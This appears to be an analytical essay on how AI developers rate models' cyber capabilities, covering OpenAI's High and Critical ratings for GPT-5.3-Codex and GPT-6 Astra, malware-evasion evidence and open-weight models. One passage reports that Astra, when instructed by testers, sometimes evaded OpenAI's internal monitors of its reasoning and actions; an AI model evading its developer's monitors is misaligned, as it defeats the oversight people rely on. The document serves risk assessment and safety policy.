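GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass every test, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. The model failed the EDR Evasion scenario, but this didn't change the decision because it had passed enough of the other scenarios.

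GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, did equally well on the hacking puzzles. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough for High, yet its CVE-Bench score was only 3 percentage points lower. With three attempts at each of 34 applications, that gap is about three successes out of 102. The margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so the scores alone can't show that the newer model was more consistent. The difference was clearer on Cyber Range, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed four more scenarios.

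A simple rule shows why a developer might apply safeguards without being sure that a model needs them:

apply the safeguards if p × L > C

Safeguards are worth applying when pL > C, where p is the chance that the model is really High, L is the harm the safeguards would prevent if it is, and C is the burden they impose, including the legitimate work they obstruct. In a hypothetical case where the burden is 1 unit and the harm prevented is 50, the safeguards are worth applying whenever p is above 2%. A developer who is 95% sure that the model is below High should therefore still apply them, because p is 5%.

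This reasoning depends on having tests that some models fail. Once every new model passes, developers can't use the tests to rule out dangerous capabilities, and the precaution becomes permanent. OpenAI has since retired both CVE-Bench and the hacking puzzles because recent models score too close to the maximum. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported a similar problem with its threshold for AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said that this was getting harder to establish with confidence and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

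### What the Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra rests on

OpenAI's first decision about GPT-6 Astra was also precautionary. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model met the Critical threshold. By 1 September, it had enough evidence to conclude that Astra did, making it the first model the company had rated Critical.

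Astra's results on a test of newer vulnerabilities are stronger evidence than its perfect score on ExploitBench. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model may have learned about some of ExploitBench's older vulnerabilities in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different known flaw, and used that one instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. On that test, Astra took control of the target program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

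Tests against real products are more convincing. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit new flaws in a widely used browser and in an operating system. Security experts supervised the tests but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. It took at most 12 hours to build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

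These results match the part of the Critical definition about zero-day exploits. OpenAI describes only two such tests in detail, so whether the results cover "many" systems is a matter of judgement. Irregular, which tested Astra separately, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The findings may differ because the targets and test conditions were different. In OpenAI's tests, Astra had the products' source code and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

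Astra's ability to avoid detection seems to have played little part in OpenAI's rating. Astra did about as well on Irregular's evasion challenges as models that OpenAI had rated lower. It did not need a better score, because zero-day exploits are enough by themselves for the rating. AISI's Zero Energy results later supported the rating, but nobody was defending the network in that test.

OpenAI's safety report does discuss another kind of evasion, in which a model hides what it is doing from its own developer. When testers told Astra to avoid OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Those monitors read the model's reasoning and actions, whereas antivirus products and EDR examine programs and computers, so this result is weak evidence of whether Astra can help malware avoid detection.

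The rating had large practical effects. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some training, attributed partly to the Hugging Face incident. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold until late August. It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, so the definitions of High and Critical may change.

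### What an evasion result would have to show

An evasion result could matter most for the thresholds that involve complete attacks or help to attackers. A study would need to meet five conditions to affect one of these thresholds.

A threshold for malware evasion would need a baseline showing what attackers can do with conventional tools. OpenAI applies a similar condition when it chooses which kinds of risk to track. The harm must be one that tools from around 2021 could not produce at the same scale, for the same attacker or at the same cost. Packers and crypting services were already available then, but equal evasion at a much lower price might still count as new.

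For a test to show that a model had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, the model's programs would have to work and evade behavioural detection as well as static scans. They would have to do so repeatedly, against several products and after vendors had seen earlier versions. The test would also have to include active defenders who could isolate a machine or investigate an alert during the attack.

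| Evidence | Conventional baseline | Attack works | Behavioural detection | Repeated success | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models rewriting malware | Rarely | Partly | Rarely | Partly | No |
| Models writing new malware | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Irregular's evasion challenges | No | Yes | Not reported separately | Yes | Not reported |
| Zero Energy range | No | Yes | No | On one network | No |
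| Trials with people | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Malware in real attacks | No | Often | Yes | Unclear | Sometimes |

None of this evidence meets all five conditions. The trials include a baseline but don't test against malware detection. The real attacks did face detection, but there is no baseline to compare them with. OpenAI's EDR Evasion scenario comes closer to an active defence because it locks a model out if it triggers too many alerts. However, it uses simulated rules and doesn't compare the model with conventional tools. BypassGym uses real endpoint products but also lacks a human baseline.

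A study in which both models and skilled people attack a defended cyber range could meet all five conditions, but it would need many runs. Suppose 15% of attempts by people with conventional tools reach the goal before the defenders stop them, and 30% of the model's attempts do. The study would need about 120 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price 120 runs would cost about $20,000. Paying the analysts and human attackers would probably cost much more, and the study would have to cover several products for its results to generalise.

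If an agent succeeded exactly as often as an expert, the result could mean different things under different thresholds. Under a threshold based on help, such as Google DeepMind's, it would matter mainly for people with less skill, because the agent would not raise the expert's own success rate. But if the agent worked without supervision, it could remove a bottleneck under OpenAI's High threshold, because there are few experts and an attacker can run many agents at once. A missing human baseline is therefore a more serious flaw in evidence about Google DeepMind's threshold than in evidence about OpenAI's.

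The study would also need to test the model without its usual refusals. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, and treats the result as a lower limit on what attackers might achieve. This is another reason the weak results of older experiments, such as *LLMalMorph*, can't show that a current model falls below the threshold.

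### The case that cyber tests overstate the risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that researchers too often treat success on a test as direct evidence of danger. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A test of a model's abilities identifies the hazard, but gives only partial information about frequency and almost none about damage.

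How often attackers use a model depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, reduces the skill they need, or helps them evade defences. The damage depends on who adopts the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many new attackers it creates. By these standards, the effect of rewriting old malware looks modest, because attackers already have cheap ways to disguise programs and the rewritten program does the same damage as the original.

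Lukošiūtė and Swanda support their argument with the example of phishing. Models were already good at writing phishing messages, but phishing reports to the FBI's complaint centre did not rise notably from 2022 to 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Another group's count of phishing fell suddenly when a free domain name service closed. This suggests that attackers were short of web addresses rather than well-written emails.

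Their other example is closer to malware detection. Since 2013, researchers have published thousands of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier, and some of these papers target malware detectors. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a striking lack of documented cases in which attackers had used mathematically optimised adversarial examples to cause harm in real systems. Real attackers usually relied on simpler tricks. They could likewise make little use of models that rewrite malware to fool classifiers, since a stolen password may be an easier way in.

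Both examples have weaknesses. The phishing figures end soon after chatbots became popular, and attackers may have been slow to adopt them. A lack of documented cases is also weaker evidence when the method is meant to avoid notice. Attackers' use of AI has grown since early 2025, and Google reported a fully automated attack in November 2026.

A model that gives no evasion uplift may still be dangerous. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it evades defences at least as well as what they already use. Attackers could therefore adopt a model that evades detection only as well as a packer if it saved them time elsewhere in the attack, such as in writing the malware or finding a way in.

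OpenAI agrees with part of this critique. It says that its tests for High are not sufficient and that people should assess frontier cyber risk across whole campaigns rather than single actions. The disagreement is mainly about what to do until better evidence is available. A false alarm wastes effort for a researcher choosing what to study, but a developer about to release a model may do much more harm by missing a danger than by raising a false alarm.

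### The case for acting before anyone can measure harm

Models can improve a great deal while developers build safeguards. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's score on one set of hacking puzzles rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI was by then planning as if each new model could reach High. Its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex took months, so starting them only after the model passed the tests would have delayed its release.

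Evidence of harm takes even longer to appear. Unit 42's records of AI-linked malware on customers' computers were more than a year old when it published them, and RAND's trial tested chatbots that agents had already surpassed. A developer that waited for strong evidence from real attacks would be deciding about models that attackers had stopped using.

Another argument for early action is that small gains can matter at scale. In AV-Comparatives' test, about 0.2% of malware samples made changes that the average product neither prevented nor reversed. If a model raised that to 0.3%, an attacker who reached a million protected computers would infect 1,000 more of them. An experiment could easily miss such a small difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a laboratory would need roughly 39,000 samples in each group, about four times as many as AV-Comparatives used.

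However, such small gains are unlikely to cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it. If each extra infection cost the victim $10,000, the 1,000 infections would cost $10 million, and $200 billion would be 20,000 times as much. A slightly better chance of staying hidden for a few days could matter a great deal in attacks where one success opens the way to many others, such as a break-in at a company that sends software updates to thousands of customers. But such attacks also depend on exploits and on moving through a network, which existing thresholds cover.

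Acting early also has drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and warned that they could interrupt legitimate security work. A safeguard might even help attackers if it keeps defenders from using a tool that attackers can get elsewhere. OpenAI tries to limit these problems by giving approved defenders more access to the model's advanced cyber abilities.

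On balance, the evidence supports applying safeguards early because models have improved quickly at exploit writing and automated attacks, and tests can show this improvement. It gives much less support for triggering a threshold on malware evasion alone. The evasion studies could still affect how strong the safeguards should be, since a model that can both break in and stay hidden leaves defenders less time to respond.

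### Models that anyone can download

Most of the safeguards that a threshold triggers work only while the developer controls the model. OpenAI can monitor conversations, close accounts and limit advanced features to approved users. These measures don't work on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Users can also retrain it to remove its refusals or to make it better at one task, as Outflank did when it trained a small model to evade malware detection. OpenAI's framework therefore suggests testing a model after extra training if the company plans to release its weights.

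Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, open-weight models would have caught up with it by August or September. They would reach the level of GPT-6 Astra in March or April 2027. These dates are rough, because the gap can change and a developer may decide not to release a model that powerful. The estimate also covers cybersecurity as a whole, so the gap in evading detection may be different.

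On this estimate, safeguards on closed models delay wide access to an ability by months, which can still be useful. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief "defender's window", in which defenders can find and fix flaws before offensive abilities become widely available. Half a year is long enough for a software company to fix many serious flaws, though some customers will be slow to install the fixes. Antivirus vendors often adapt faster, as they did with the ChatGPT variants that Huang and colleagues uploaded. But an attacker with an open-weight model can keep producing new variants.

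Open-weight models also complicate the choice of baseline. If researchers compare each new closed model with the best open-weight one, its uplift may always look small, even while attackers' abilities grow quickly. For example, if five models in a row each raised the success rate by 6 percentage points over the best open-weight model at the time, every gain would look modest, but the total would be 30 points. OpenAI avoids this problem by using 2021 tools as its baseline. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic avoids it by comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

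A fixed baseline measures how much AI has changed the danger overall, but not how much a developer can reduce that danger by restricting one more model, which depends on what attackers could use instead. Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic cites a similar problem as the reason it now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

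Defences on the victim's side don't depend on any model developer's policy. EDR that recognises file theft can do so whether the attacker used a closed model, an open-weight model or no model at all.
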